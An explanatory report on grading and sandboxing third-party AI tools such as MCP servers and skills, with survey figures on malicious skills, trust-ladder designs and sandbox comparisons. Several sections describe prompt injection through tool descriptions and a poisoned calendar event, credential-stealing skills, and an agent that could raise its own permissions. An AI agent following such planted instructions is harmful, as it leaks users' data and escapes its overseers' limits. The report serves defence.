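# Tiered trust and sandboxing for third-party AI tools

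## What third-party AI tools are and why platforms grade them

Tiered trust is a way of deciding how much freedom an AI system should give to tools written by outsiders. A new tool starts with few permissions, inside a sandbox that limits what it can reach. Testers examine it more than once, and the platform grants it more permissions as evidence in its favour builds up. In some schemes, a tool can eventually become certified. App stores and distributors of open-source software have faced a similar decision for years.

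A third-party tool is software, or a set of written instructions, that an outside developer supplies and an AI system can call or follow. Examples include plugins, connectors, and two newer forms, MCP servers and skills. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to AI applications through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an AI system loads when a task needs it. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reported more than 10,000 active public MCP servers in December 2025.

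The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes how a model without tools can only suggest steps, which the user then has to carry out one at a time. With tools, the model becomes an agent that can read the user's calendar and send email itself. This ability to act makes tools useful, but it also means someone has to ask who wrote them.

### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a user asks for the weather in New York. The client, the application that sits between the user, the model and the tools, has already requested and received a list of tools from a weather server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification for this exchange, gives an example in which the list contains one tool, with a name, a one-line description and a schema that takes a location as text. The client gives the model this list along with the user's question. The model selects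 the tool and fills in "New York". The client sends the call to the server, which runs its code and returns a short text reporting 72°F and partly cloudy skies. The model uses that text to write its answer.

The developer supplies the tool's description, the code that runs and the result, and the model reads the description and the result as plain text. The description reaches the model before any call. *Model Context Protocol*, a guide to the standard by the security firm Trail of Bits, documents malicious servers that plant instructions in the description to steer the model without anyone calling the tool.

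The protocol offers little protection of its own. It recommends but does not require that a person be able to refuse a tool call, and it lets a server change its list of tools over time. A server can label a tool as read-only or destructive, but clients must treat these labels as untrusted unless they trust the server. A Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post explains that a server can mark a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that servers declare a tool's inputs and outputs but not the access it needs, so a server that offers file search may also be able to run any command on the machine.

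### What a reviewer can inspect

How much a reviewer can learn about a tool depends on where it runs. A local tool runs on the user's own machine, so the reviewer can obtain the package, read the code, run it somewhere safe and watch which files and network addresses it accesses. A remote tool runs on the developer's servers. The reviewer can see its description, its schema and its answers to test calls, but not its code, which the developer can replace between calls. However, a remote tool receives only what the client sends it, while an unconfined local tool can access anything the user's account can.

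Skills made only of text are hard to vet, even though a reviewer can read every word. The effect of an instruction depends on the model that follows it and on the agent's other tools, and a skill can direct the agent to fetch further instructions from a web page that the reviewer never saw. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 88.5% of the 31,132 skills it analysed contained no scripts. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 malicious skills and found 84.2% of the labelled weaknesses in the instruction file and only 8.5% in executable code. A reviewer who only runs a code scanner would miss most of these weaknesses.

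### Four ways a tool does harm

The simplest risk is a tool designed to be malicious. On ClawHub, the marketplace for skills that extend the open-source agent OpenClaw, the security company Koi (2026) found a supposed weather tool that read the agent's credentials file and sent the contents to an outside address. The tool didn't need to break in, because installing a skill typically gives it the user's full local privileges, as Liu, Chen and colleagues note. Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, adds that a malicious skill can also act through the agent's logged-in sessions.

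A third-party tool can be unsafe even when its developer means well. Trail of Bits gives the example of MCP servers that store access keys in plain text, in files that any other program on the machine can open.

A third route is to change the tool later. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported findings by Zenity Labs, a security research group, that attackers had cloned existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. A reviewer who saw only the first version could have approved it in good faith.

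The last is the oddest, because the tool itself may work as its developer intended. Prompt injection is text that reaches a model as data but acts on it as an instruction. The Model Context Protocol post describes a demonstration in which researchers put such text in the description of a calendar event. An ordinary calendar server delivered the event to the model, and a tool for running code let the model act on it. The post cites the programmer Simon Willison's analysis that data theft becomes possible once an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Users routinely mix tools from several servers, so the danger comes from the combination of tools in a session, which is a problem for any scheme that grades tools one at a time.

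### Four safeguards and the question each answers

Platforms have several kinds of check available, and people often treat one as a substitute for another.

Sandboxing limits which files, network addresses, credentials and programs a tool can reach, whatever the tool tries to do, and it works even if nobody understands the tool. In a review, a person or program examines the tool and judges what it appears to do. Certification is a named body's statement that the tool met stated requirements when that body examined it. Provenance is a verifiable record of who built a piece of software, from what source and by what process.

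Each safeguard leaves gaps against the four harms. For a malicious tool, even perfect provenance establishes only who built it. Review can catch malicious design and careless flaws, but it gives the user little assurance about later versions. A calendar server from an honest developer would pass review and earn its certificate, and still deliver the poisoned event. A sandbox limits the damage in all four cases, but it can't block dangerous access that the tool needs to do its job, such as an email tool's ability to send email.

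### How common harmful tools are

Published rates run from under 0.2% to over 26%, and most of that spread comes from what the researchers counted.

The high figure, 26.1%, is from Liu, Wang and colleagues. In December 2025 they collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, then dropped duplicates, near-empty files, non-English skills and 7,353 whose repositories had disappeared. That left 31,132 skills, and the 26.1% is a share of those, not of the full 42,447 to which Bhardwaj, for example, attaches it. The team ran pattern-matching and text scanners over the skills and had a language model judge the candidates. A skill counted if it showed any of 14 patterns, including software components with no fixed version and requests for more access than the task needed. The team acknowledges that its method cannot distinguish between malice, negligence and code that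 is merely risky. They estimate the true rate at between 23% and 30%. They found high-severity patterns in 5.2% of skills and read these as strongly suggesting malicious intent.

An overlapping team, Liu, Chen and colleagues, returned to the same two marketplaces in January 2026 with a stricter test. Of 98,380 skills, 4,287 matched a suspicious pattern. The researchers ran these in isolated containers baited with fake credentials, and 762 did something that warranted a closer look. Two reviewers confirmed 157 of them as malicious, or 0.16% of all the skills. Most of the other 605 were benign tools with security functions, such as password managers and programs for testing a company's defences. A month earlier, the previous study had found patterns suggesting malice at about thirty times the rate that reviewers confirmed here.

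The 0.16% figure is a minimum, because the researchers reviewed a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates and judged 1.9% of them to be attacks missed by their test. If that share held for all the unconfirmed candidates, it would add about 80 skills. Another 93.2% of those reviewed contained dormant triggers that did not fire during the 60-second runs, and it is unknown how many of these were hostile.

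Koi audited all 2,857 listings on ClawHub around the start of February 2026 and found that 341 of them, or 11.9%, were malicious. It traced 335 of these to what appeared to be a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as tools such as cryptocurrency trackers and video summarisers. Their professional-looking documentation listed a "prerequisite" to install first, which was malware that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. According to Bhardwaj, ClawHub required no review, signature or declaration of capabilities, and VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that any GitHub account more than a week old could publish.

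Without that campaign, six of the remaining 2,522 skills are malicious, or 0.24%, close to the rate on the other marketplaces. The 11.9% better reflects what one determined group can do to an open marketplace in a few days than how common bad tools usually are.

Later counts of malicious skills on ClawHub rose as the marketplace grew. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 among more than 10,700 skills. The security company Antiy counted 1,184 across the repository's history, and VPNCentral reports that these came from 12 accounts, one of which published 677. Snyk, another security company, scanned 3,984 ClawHub skills and found a critical issue in 13.4%, but its reviewers confirmed malicious content in only 76. *Technical Report* (2026) gives the same count of 76. It treats republished copies as separate cases and notes that there was no time to review everything the detector flagged.

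Three broader surveys followed. *MalSkills* (2026) covered about 150,000 skills from seven registries; its detector flagged 620, and manual review confirmed 400 of them. ESET, an antivirus company, analysed roughly 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026 and classed about 25,000 as suspicious and more than 3,000 as malicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026). *SkillsMetric* (2026) scored the instruction files of 138,133 skills, but not their scripts, and flagged 1.75%.

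| Source | Skills examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | Any of 14 risky patterns | 26.1% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | Malice seen in a test run and confirmed by reviewers | 157 (0.16%) |
| Koi, early February 2026 | 2,857 | Malice found in an audit of every ClawHub listing | 341 (11.9%) |
| Koi, mid-February 2026 | Over 10,700 | Malice found in continued scanning of ClawHub | 824 (about 7.7%) |
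| Snyk | 3,984 | Malicious content confirmed by reviewers | 76 (1.9%) |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | Malice confirmed by reviewers | 400 (about 0.27%) |
| ESET, in Expert Insights | About 900,000 | ESET's own "malicious" category | Over 3,000 (about 0.3%) |
| *SkillsMetric* | 138,133 | High risk score on the instruction file | 1.75% |

Surveys that cover many marketplaces and count only malicious skills find roughly two or three per thousand. That is probably the best available estimate of the background rate, though each count omits skills that its detector missed or that marketplaces had already removed. The 400 cases in *MalSkills* include 262 previously undisclosed ones from three registries that already ran security scans. *MalSkillBench* (2026) traced 703 confirmed malicious skills from ClawHub to just 50 accounts, which suggests that platforms should examine publishers as closely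 as skills.

### Why a ladder instead of a gate

A marketplace that can only accept or reject skills has to choose a threshold, and given the figures above, every choice looks bad. If the two marketplaces in the January study had rejected every skill that matched a suspicious pattern, they would have turned away 4,130 other skills to stop 157 malicious ones. Many of those others would have been useful. *SkillsMetric* inspected its highest-scoring skills by hand and found mostly legitimate security tools. The results also depend on the scanner. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three security scanners on 61,990 OpenClaw skills and found that they disagreed on 23,702, or 38%.

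A strict gate hurts new developers most. They have no track record to offset a suspicious-looking line of code, and a refusal keeps them from getting the users who would help them build one. A lenient gate avoids this problem but lets in harmful tools, as happened on ClawHub in February 2026.

The problem for users is that a single approval covers too many actions. Xiong and Zhang found signs of privileged actions, such as running commands or handling credentials, in 85.06% of the skills they could read, so a marketplace cannot simply exclude powerful tools. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) argues that malicious intent and excessive authority are separate properties, and that earlier studies of skills had not measured both across the same marketplace. A harmless skill can have far more access than it needs. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe a "consent gap" between what users approve and what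 skills do, because after one approval a skill can keep reading files, downloading code and opening network connections without asking again. According to the Model Context Protocol post, most MCP clients treat installation itself as the sign of trust.

A tiered system replaces the single decision to admit or reject a tool with several smaller ones. At the lowest tier, an unknown tool runs with no credentials, a short list of permitted network addresses and no power to take irreversible actions, such as sending a payment. The platform can admit almost any tool at this tier because a mistake does little harm. Each higher tier gives more access and requires more evidence, such as test results and a record of use without incident, and at the top tier a named body certifies the tool. A tool can also move down. Many tools never need to leave the lowest tier, such as a weather service that contacts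 one address and reads no files. A patient attacker can earn access with an honest first version and abuse it in a later one, so a promotion is only as reliable as the platform's control over what the developer changes afterwards.

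## Setting the tiers and what each one permits

A tier is well defined if two people who read its definition would let the same tool do the same things. The definition needs four entries: the evidence a tool needs to enter the tier, the permissions it has there, the actions a person must still approve, and who may move the tool up or down. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for AI coding agents, largely defines its five levels this way. At the middle level, an agent may edit files without approval at each step, and a person reviews only the claims the system has marked as unverified or contested. One condition for reaching that level is that every claim the agent makes is either verified or explicitly flagged.

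Permissions and approvals need separate entries because approving an action doesn't change what it does. For example, a manager's approval doesn't make a sent email retrievable. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) explains that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the tool and how hard the action is to reverse in practice, regardless of who authorised it.

Most published ladders have four levels, apparently by convention. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) names its four after job grades, from Intern to Principal. The four designs described below also have four levels, but each is precise about a different entry and vague about others. A platform writing its own ladder would benefit from borrowing from all of them.

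### When a person must approve

A signature shows where a skill came from, but not whether the skill's behavior matches its manifest, the declared list of what it needs. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) therefore treats every skill as untrusted code until someone verifies it, and bases the amount of human approval on how far that verification has gone.

The design sorts actions by whether the runtime, the software that carries out the agent's tool calls, can undo them alone. A file change that the runtime still holds in memory is reversible. Sending an email is irreversible, and so is posting to a public channel or deleting a file from a server that the runtime doesn't control. Reversible actions need no approval at any level. Irreversible ones follow the skill's level:

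| Level | Basis for the level | Irreversible actions on the skill's declared list |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None; this is the default | A person approves each one |
| Declared | An authorised signer has examined the skill and vouches that its effects stay within the list | They run without a prompt, and the runtime logs them |
| Tested | The skill has also passed adversarial test runs | The same, and the runtime ends the session if its log and the actual changes disagree |
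| Formal | A program has proved that the skill stays within the list | The same as for tested |

The main change is from the unverified to the declared level, where the runtime stops requiring a person's approval for anything on the list. It relies on one signer's statement, before anyone has tested the skill. The tested level adds a check during the session, and the formal level, which Metere calls aspirational, changes nothing while the skill runs. The four levels therefore have only two approval rules. A platform that wants test results before a third-party tool can send email without approval should keep requiring approval until the tool reaches the tested level.

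Metere is inconsistent about actions missing from the list. In one passage the runtime denies them outright, and in another it sends them to an approver, who may be a person. Denying them seems better for third-party tools, because a developer who needs another permission can declare it and go through review again.

The operator (whoever runs the agent) decides which signers may vouch for which levels, and the runtime rejects any skill marked with a higher level than its signer may vouch for. A skill's level cannot rise during a session. If the agent tries to rewrite a skill it has loaded, a person must approve the change, and the new version must be verified again before the next session.

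Metere argues against asking users about every irreversible action because busy people end up approving everything, and there is now some evidence for this. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from a test by the company, described on the website Hyrax, in which human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while an automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own automatic mode, but the decline within a session is hard to explain except by fatigue.

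Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of plans, the longer proposals that the agent submits before it starts work. People seem to read when there is something substantial to judge. A ladder should therefore require approval only for the few actions where a person's judgement matters.

### What a tool can reach

*SoK* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026), a survey of agent skills, bases its trust tiers on access. At tier 1, the agent sees only the skill's name and description. At tier 2, it loads the full instructions. At tier 3, the skill can act, but either the user approves each action or the skill runs in a constrained sandbox. At tier 4, the skill acts without approval, within preset limits and under monitoring. Untrusted skills start at tier 1, and moving a skill up requires an explicit decision backed by a check of its provenance.

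Tier 2 is the weak point. A model that has read a skill's instructions can usually also call tools, so the instructions can lead to actions even if no one has moved the skill to tier 3. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that tier 2 isolates the skill only if the runtime makes loading read-only and requires separate approval for tool calls. Tier 1 has a milder form of the same problem, because a malicious description can contain instructions to load the skill at a higher tier. The runtime therefore has to set the tier independently of the skill's text.

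The lowest tiers here are stricter than Metere's, where even an unverified skill loads in full and can take reversible actions. They suit skills better than MCP servers, because a remote server has no instruction file to withhold. For a server, the lowest tiers determine only whether the client shows the tool to the model and whether the model may call it.

Metere's paper is more useful on how to word permissions. It lists nine kinds, most of which specify a target or limit, such as a host to contact, a folder to read, a channel to post to, or a maximum payment. Permission to contact one named host lets a weather tool do its job and little else, whereas "network access" would let it send data anywhere.

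Jiang and colleagues ask for reliable behaviour over "multiple invocations" before promotion from tier 3 to tier 4, and say a single safety violation should trigger demotion. They don't say how many invocations are enough or who decides.

### Who may promote a tool

*The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) defines four levels of autonomy for a company's own agents and sets the level separately for each skill. A "skill" here is closer to a type of work, such as assessing a sales lead. At the shadow level, the agent drafts actions but never carries them out. At assist, a person approves each draft. At autonomous-sampled, the agent acts and a person checks a sample. At full autonomy, the company audits the work afterwards. One sales agent can have full autonomy for assessing leads and remain at shadow for negotiating contracts. Legal commitments, large refunds and hiring decisions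 always need approval.

Only a person can raise a level. Ordinary code that follows fixed rules may lower one after a serious drop in performance. No AI agent can write to the field that stores the level, and each change leaves a signed entry in a version history. The agent reads documents from outside the company, and without these rules, text in one of them could cause it to raise its own level.

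Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026) gives each agent a trust score out of 1,000 and, by default, lets an agent with 900 or more modify policies. An agent that reaches this level can then change the rules that put it there. Larsen and Moghaddam's restriction is safer. For a third-party tool, it should also cover the developer, who may apply for promotion and supply evidence but shouldn't decide whether the tool is promoted.

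Larsen and Moghaddam's position paper has no deployment data. They also point out that their levels restrict an agent's actions but not its reading, so an agent at the shadow level can still read everything in the company's shared files. That would be a serious gap for a third-party tool, because someone stealing data needs only read access.

Other designs also make promotion slower than demotion. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, recommends at least three work cycles before the first promotion, five before the second and eight before the third, and lets any team member demote without formal approval. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026) gives the tool more protection by requiring it to pass through monitored and restricted states before anyone can revoke it. That suits a tool that has become unreliable, but a platform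 that catches a tool stealing passwords needs to be able to remove it in one step.

### How long a clean record should be

A common rule of thumb is to stop asking after ten clean approvals. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, show how little ten runs establish. A tool that failed 25.9% of the time would still have a 5% chance of ten clean runs in a row. To rule out a failure rate of ε or more with 95% confidence, a tool needs N clean runs, where

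N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε), rounded up.

That means 29 runs to rule out a 10% failure rate, 59 for 5%, 149 for 2% and 598 for 0.5%.

The number of human decisions can be much higher, because one rejection resets the count to zero in this design. If a tool's true failure rate is 2%, a reviewer would make 965 decisions on average before seeing 149 clean ones in a row. A tool that fails once in a thousand runs would need only about 161. The rule therefore adds few decisions for tools comfortably better than the threshold and many for tools near it, which is roughly what a platform should want.

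Taneja and Weber point out that a tool builds its record while a person checks every action, and promotion removes that person. More runs don't solve this problem, since a clean run may reflect a careful reviewer or a careless one. In an earlier paper, *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) warn that a low correction rate can mean that reviewers have stopped looking, and recommend planting occasional errors to find out. They require both measured evidence and a recorded human decision for most promotions. One of their conditions needs rewording. It requires the correction rate to be lower than it was three evaluation periods earlier, so a tool that never needed a correction could never qualify.

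The formula also treats failures as independent accidents, but a malicious developer can make a tool behave perfectly for 149 runs and attack on the next. Clean runs are decent evidence of reliability, but a tier system needs better evidence of honesty, such as code review and a verified developer identity.

Even a reliable tool will eventually fail if it acts often enough. A tool with a 0.5% failure rate will fail five times on average in a thousand unattended actions, and has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once. Taneja and Weber conclude that some actions should never become automatic, and they put 13 of their 33 classes in this group, including deleting code repositories and changing access rights. Metere, by contrast, lets a declared skill take any irreversible action on its list. He bases permission on how well someone has checked the tool, while Taneja and Weber consider how bad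 the worst outcome would be. For severe actions, Taneja and Weber's view is more convincing, because a clean record doesn't reduce the damage when a failure happens.

### Turning evidence into a score

SkillFortify, the analysis tool that Bhardwaj built, computes a level from a formula. It rates a skill from 0 to 1 on four signals. Provenance (P) runs from an unsigned, anonymous skill to one that a verified organisation has signed and that others can rebuild from source. Behaviour (B) is the result of static analysis, which examines the skill without running it. Community (C) covers use, age and reviews, and history (H) covers past vulnerabilities and incidents. With the default weights, the score is

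T = 0.3P + 0.3B + 0.2C + 0.2H.

A skill that relies on other skills takes on their risk, so SkillFortify multiplies T by the lowest score among everything the skill depends on, directly or indirectly. The result then shrinks with the number of days, t, since the last update:

T(t) = T × (lowest dependency score) × e^(−0.01t).

A result below 0.25 is L0 ("unsigned"), 0.25 to below 0.5 is L1 ("signed"), 0.5 to below 0.75 is L2 ("community verified"), and 0.75 or above is L3 ("formally verified").

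A skill that scores 0.8 would be L3 on its own, but if its weakest dependency scores 0.6, its score falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which makes it L1. If the developer then stops maintaining it, the score falls below 0.25 after ln(0.48/0.25)/0.01, or about 65 days, and the skill drops to L0. Only the weakest dependency counts, so adding nine more that score 0.6 would not change the score. Replacing the weakest dependency with one that scores 0.95 would raise the skill's score to 0.76 and make it L3, provided its other dependencies score at least 0.95.

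The score decays quickly when a skill isn't updated. A skill with a perfect score and perfect dependencies loses L3 after 29 days, and one that starts at 0.8 loses it within a week. Bhardwaj notes that half the default rate would be closer to the pace at which abandoned open-source packages accumulate security risk. A simple weather tool may need no updates for a year without becoming more dangerous.

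The clock also restarts with every update. SkillFortify recalculates the four signals at that point, but a developer can still recover the lost points by releasing a trivial change. A platform would do better to count time from the last examination, so that an update triggers a new check but restores no points by itself.

### "Formally verified" without a proof

The table tests whether the level names are accurate by applying the weights to five imaginary skills, all with no dependencies and updated today. It assumes that a new skill with no incidents has a clean history.

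| Skill | P | B | C | H | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, signed by an organisation, nothing found in analysis | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | L3, "formally verified" |
| New and unsigned, nothing found | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | L2, "community verified" |
| New and unsigned, some findings | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.35 | L1, "signed" |
| Popular and signed, many findings but none critical | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | L3, "formally verified" |
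| Popular and signed, critical violation found | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | L2, "community verified" |

A skill can reach L3 on its first day with no users. This is arguably justified, because SkillFortify's analysis comes with a theorem that, within what the analysis models, a skill with no findings cannot exceed its declared capabilities. One could call that a kind of formal verification, although the theorem doesn't cover commands that a skill assembles while running or how a model interprets the skill's written instructions.

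The result for the popular skill with many findings is harder to defend. The skill did not pass the analysis but still becomes "formally verified", because a skill with full marks elsewhere needs a behaviour score of only about 0.17. Bhardwaj's written description of L3 requires a skill to pass the analysis, but the formula doesn't enforce this. The last row is the most worrying in practice, because Bhardwaj suggests that a company might require L2 for all skills in production, and a skill with a critical violation would meet that requirement.

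The other level names can also be wrong, since an unsigned skill can be rated "signed" and a skill with no users can be rated "community verified". These errors all happen because the score adds the signals together, so a strong signal can make up for a weak one. The community signal is also easy to fake. Jiang and colleagues report that the most-downloaded skill on ClawHub owed its rank to 4,000 faked downloads and contained nine vulnerabilities. A better rule would keep the score but add a minimum requirement for each level, so that no skill reaches L3 without passing the analysis or L1 without a signature.

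### Levels or scores

Metere rejects continuous scores because an agent could argue itself into gradually greater permission, whereas a fixed level requires a decision that people can audit and revoke at once. The objection doesn't quite apply to SkillFortify, since the agent doesn't calculate the score. But a developer can work on whichever signal is easiest to raise, which has much the same effect.

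Scores also depend on the choice of weights. Bhardwaj scored ten skills under 100 random sets of weights and found that a skill's score typically varied by about 13% around its average. For a skill averaging 0.8, that is a range of roughly 0.7 to 0.9, which includes the boundary between L2 and L3, so the choice of weights could change the skill's level.

Still, a score can use evidence that arrives gradually and show that a tool is getting worse before it crosses a threshold. mosiddi describes how Microsoft's toolkit combines scores with tiers. Each agent's score places it in one of four rings. The boundaries are at 400, 700 and 900, but an organisation can change them. New agents start in the lowest ring, where they can only read and run inside a sandbox, and scores fall when an agent goes without positive signals.

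Any score has to be converted into a level, because a tool either can send an email or can't. For permissions, good marks in one area shouldn't make up for a failure in another. Reviewers can sensibly use a score to choose which tools to look at next, but a tool should get permissions only when it meets every condition on a written list.

### Attaching trust to a tool, a developer or a permission

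Trust in a developer is easy to administer, since one identity check covers everything that developer publishes. It also suits marketplaces like ClawHub, where a handful of accounts published most of the malicious skills. But accounts can change hands, and an honest developer can still write a tool carelessly. A platform should count serious misconduct against all of a developer's tools, while a good record should at most shorten the queue for the next one.

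A single trust rating is too coarse for a tool that does several things, though it is easy to show to users as a badge. Searching an inbox and sending a message from it carry different risks, and a tool can be good at one and bad at the other.

Taneja and Weber attach trust to permissions, with a separate record for each class of action on each resource. They found 705 skills on ClawHub, from 135 publishers, that every scanner rated clean but that contained an instruction for the agent to download a script and run it immediately. One publisher accounted for 506 of them. Of 100 skills checked by hand, 92 did contain the instruction, and none of those 92 showed signs of malice. Yet two widely used security standards restrict running unreviewed scripts, so a bank might forbid what a two-person startup allows. Whether to permit such a skill therefore depends on the organisation, even with perfect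 evidence that the skill is harmless.

Separate permissions can also reduce the number of prompts. In a trial with 53 skills, Taneja and Weber's gate stopped the agent 170 times. Letting the agent read, edit documentation, run tests and use ordinary commands unattended would have removed 145 of those stops and kept the ones for dangerous actions.

The drawback is that permissions interact, as the poisoned calendar event showed. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes an agent that reads sensitive data, compresses it and sends it out, using a different authorised tool for each step. Some rules therefore have to apply to the whole session, such as blocking outside network access once the agent has read private files.

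In practice a platform will need all three. It can grant permissions one at a time, set a ceiling for the tool as a whole, and suspend every tool from a developer caught in an attack. Taneja and Weber propose such a ceiling for skills that a registry has not rated clean. The operator can keep requiring approval for all of such a skill's actions, whatever its record.

*Skill-as-API* (2026) goes further and lets trust expire with use. After completing a joint task, the other party drops one tier, though not below "known", and keeps only the evidence, which can count toward a later promotion. This would hinder an attacker who builds up a good record and waits to exploit it. It would also require many more approvals, which would lead to approval fatigue.

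### A ladder for an email tool

The following ladder combines these pieces for a tool that helps with email. The thresholds are illustrative, and an organisation with different risks should change them.

| Tier | Evidence needed | What the tool may do | What a person approves | Who may promote it to this tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | Verified developer, complete list of permissions, scan with no unresolved serious findings | Read one folder and contact only the mail service | The choice of folder | The platform, automatically |
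| 2. Draft | Human review of this version, and tests with emails that contain prompt injection | Also save drafts | Every message, because the user sends it | A platform reviewer |
| 3. Send with approval | 149 consecutive pilot drafts with no wrong recipient or leaked information; reviewers also see planted errors | Also send one message at a time | The recipients, text and attachments of each message | A platform reviewer, then the user's organisation |
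| 4. Send alone | Certification of this version, and a clean record at tier 3 for the same kind of message | Also send routine messages to listed recipients, with no attachments and a daily limit | Anything outside those limits | The organisation's administrator, for each kind of message separately |

An automatic rule or any reviewer can immediately move a tool to a lower tier, but only a person can move it back up. A confirmed data theft removes the tool altogether.

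Reading comes first because it changes nothing in the mailbox, but it can expose login codes and password-reset links, which the mail client should withhold from the tool at every tier. If the tool runs on the developer's servers, whatever it reads leaves the user's control, and no sandbox on the user's machine can bring it back. A remote tool should therefore start with a test mailbox.

Drafting is the most useful tier relative to its risk. The user can delete a bad draft, and every draft the user sends or corrects adds to the evidence for tier 3. The pilot should count only drafts from users with no connection to the developer, because the developer could otherwise produce 149 good drafts in an afternoon.

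Tier 4 needs limits because a clean record doesn't make sending reversible. If the mail client holds each message for ten minutes, the user can cancel it during that time, and the limits on recipients and volume contain the damage from any message the user misses. The client has to check recipients itself when it sends. Taneja and Weber found a skill whose instructions sent messages to a fixed address without confirmation, and which contained no code for a command-level check to inspect. A recipient list doesn't control what a message says, so tier 4 should cover only messages with predictable content, such as appointment reminders, and a bank might reasonably stop at tier 3.

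No tier should let a tool take certain actions. For example, a rule that forwards all incoming mail takes one click to approve and then sends every future message without further approval, so the user should set it up by hand.

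## Building the sandbox for untested tools

A tier may limit a new tool to reading one folder, but the limit protects nothing unless something outside the tool enforces it. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) gives a sensible minimum for an MCP server. The server can write only to named folders and contact only listed addresses. It has fixed limits on processor time, memory and disk space, and it inherits no passwords or keys from the machine.

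Many users run coding agents without a sandbox. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that in July 2026 the sandbox in Anthropic's Claude Code was optional. OpenClaw, whose marketplace hosted the ClawHavoc campaign, had none. In an informal survey of 68 coding-agent users, drawn from personal contacts and online groups, *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) found that fewer than 40% ran their agents in a sandbox.

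### Five ways to confine a program

A program opens files and network connections by sending requests, called system calls, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sandboxes differ mainly in what handles those requests.

An operating-system sandbox runs the tool on the machine's own kernel and gives the kernel a list of what the tool may access. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux version that needs no administrator rights.

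A container gives the tool its own files and hides other programs from it, but the tool's system calls still go to the host's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel flaw exploitable from one container is therefore exploitable from all of them.

A user-space kernel is an ordinary program that handles system calls in the kernel's place. gVisor is a widely used example. The host kernel can interrupt the tool at each system call and hand control to gVisor, according to its *Platform Guide*. gVisor still depends on the host kernel, but it is allowed to make only 84 kinds of system call, according to *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026). Docker's standard filter for containers allows 361.

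A small virtual machine, or microVM, runs the tool on a separate kernel with simulated hardware. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through the program that runs the virtual machine.

WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs. *Accelerating QUIC Encryption in WebAssembly Using WASM-SIMD* (2026) explains that a WebAssembly program has its own block of memory and can reach the host only through functions that the host gives it. This isolation holds only if the runtime, the software that executes the program, has no serious flaws.

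Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested five sandbox products with 28 checks for host details that a program inside could read. The container exposed ten, including disk serial numbers. gVisor exposed two. Of the three small virtual machines, one exposed a single detail and the others exposed none. These counts measure how much host information each sandbox exposes, but not how easily a tool could escape.

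A sandbox's security depends on its settings and upkeep as well as its type. The container product in this test ran with Docker's standard filter switched off, and at least one product used an isolation engine that was more than a year out of date.

### What isolation costs

In *Goldilocks Isolation*, Moore and Zenla (2025) timed several of these systems on one machine. They work for Edera, which sells a competing product, but the table does not include that product. The Sandlock figures and the database test come from Wang and Zheng, who built Sandlock. For WebAssembly, the QUIC paper cites earlier tests in which calculations ran within 20% of normal speed on common desktop and server processors and within 35% on Arm processors. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) measured a 23.6% slowdown on a small device.

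| Technology | What it shares with the host | Start-up time | Speed once running | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox (Sandlock) | Kernel and installed software | About 5 ms extra | No measurable slowdown in a database test | Common build tools ran once they had temporary folders |
| Container (Docker) | Kernel | 572 ms | 76% of normal speed in the database test; 15 ms in a web-server test | Runs most Linux software |
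| User-space kernel (gVisor) | Kernel, behind a substitute | 684 ms | 220 ms in the same web-server test | Some programs need system calls that it handles differently |
| Small virtual machine (Kata Containers, Firecracker) | Hardware and the virtual machine manager | 1,913 ms and 2,422 ms | Kata came close to Docker in the web-server test | The host must support hardware virtualisation |
| WebAssembly | The runtime's process | Not measured in these tests | Calculations up to about 35% slower | The developer must compile the tool for it |

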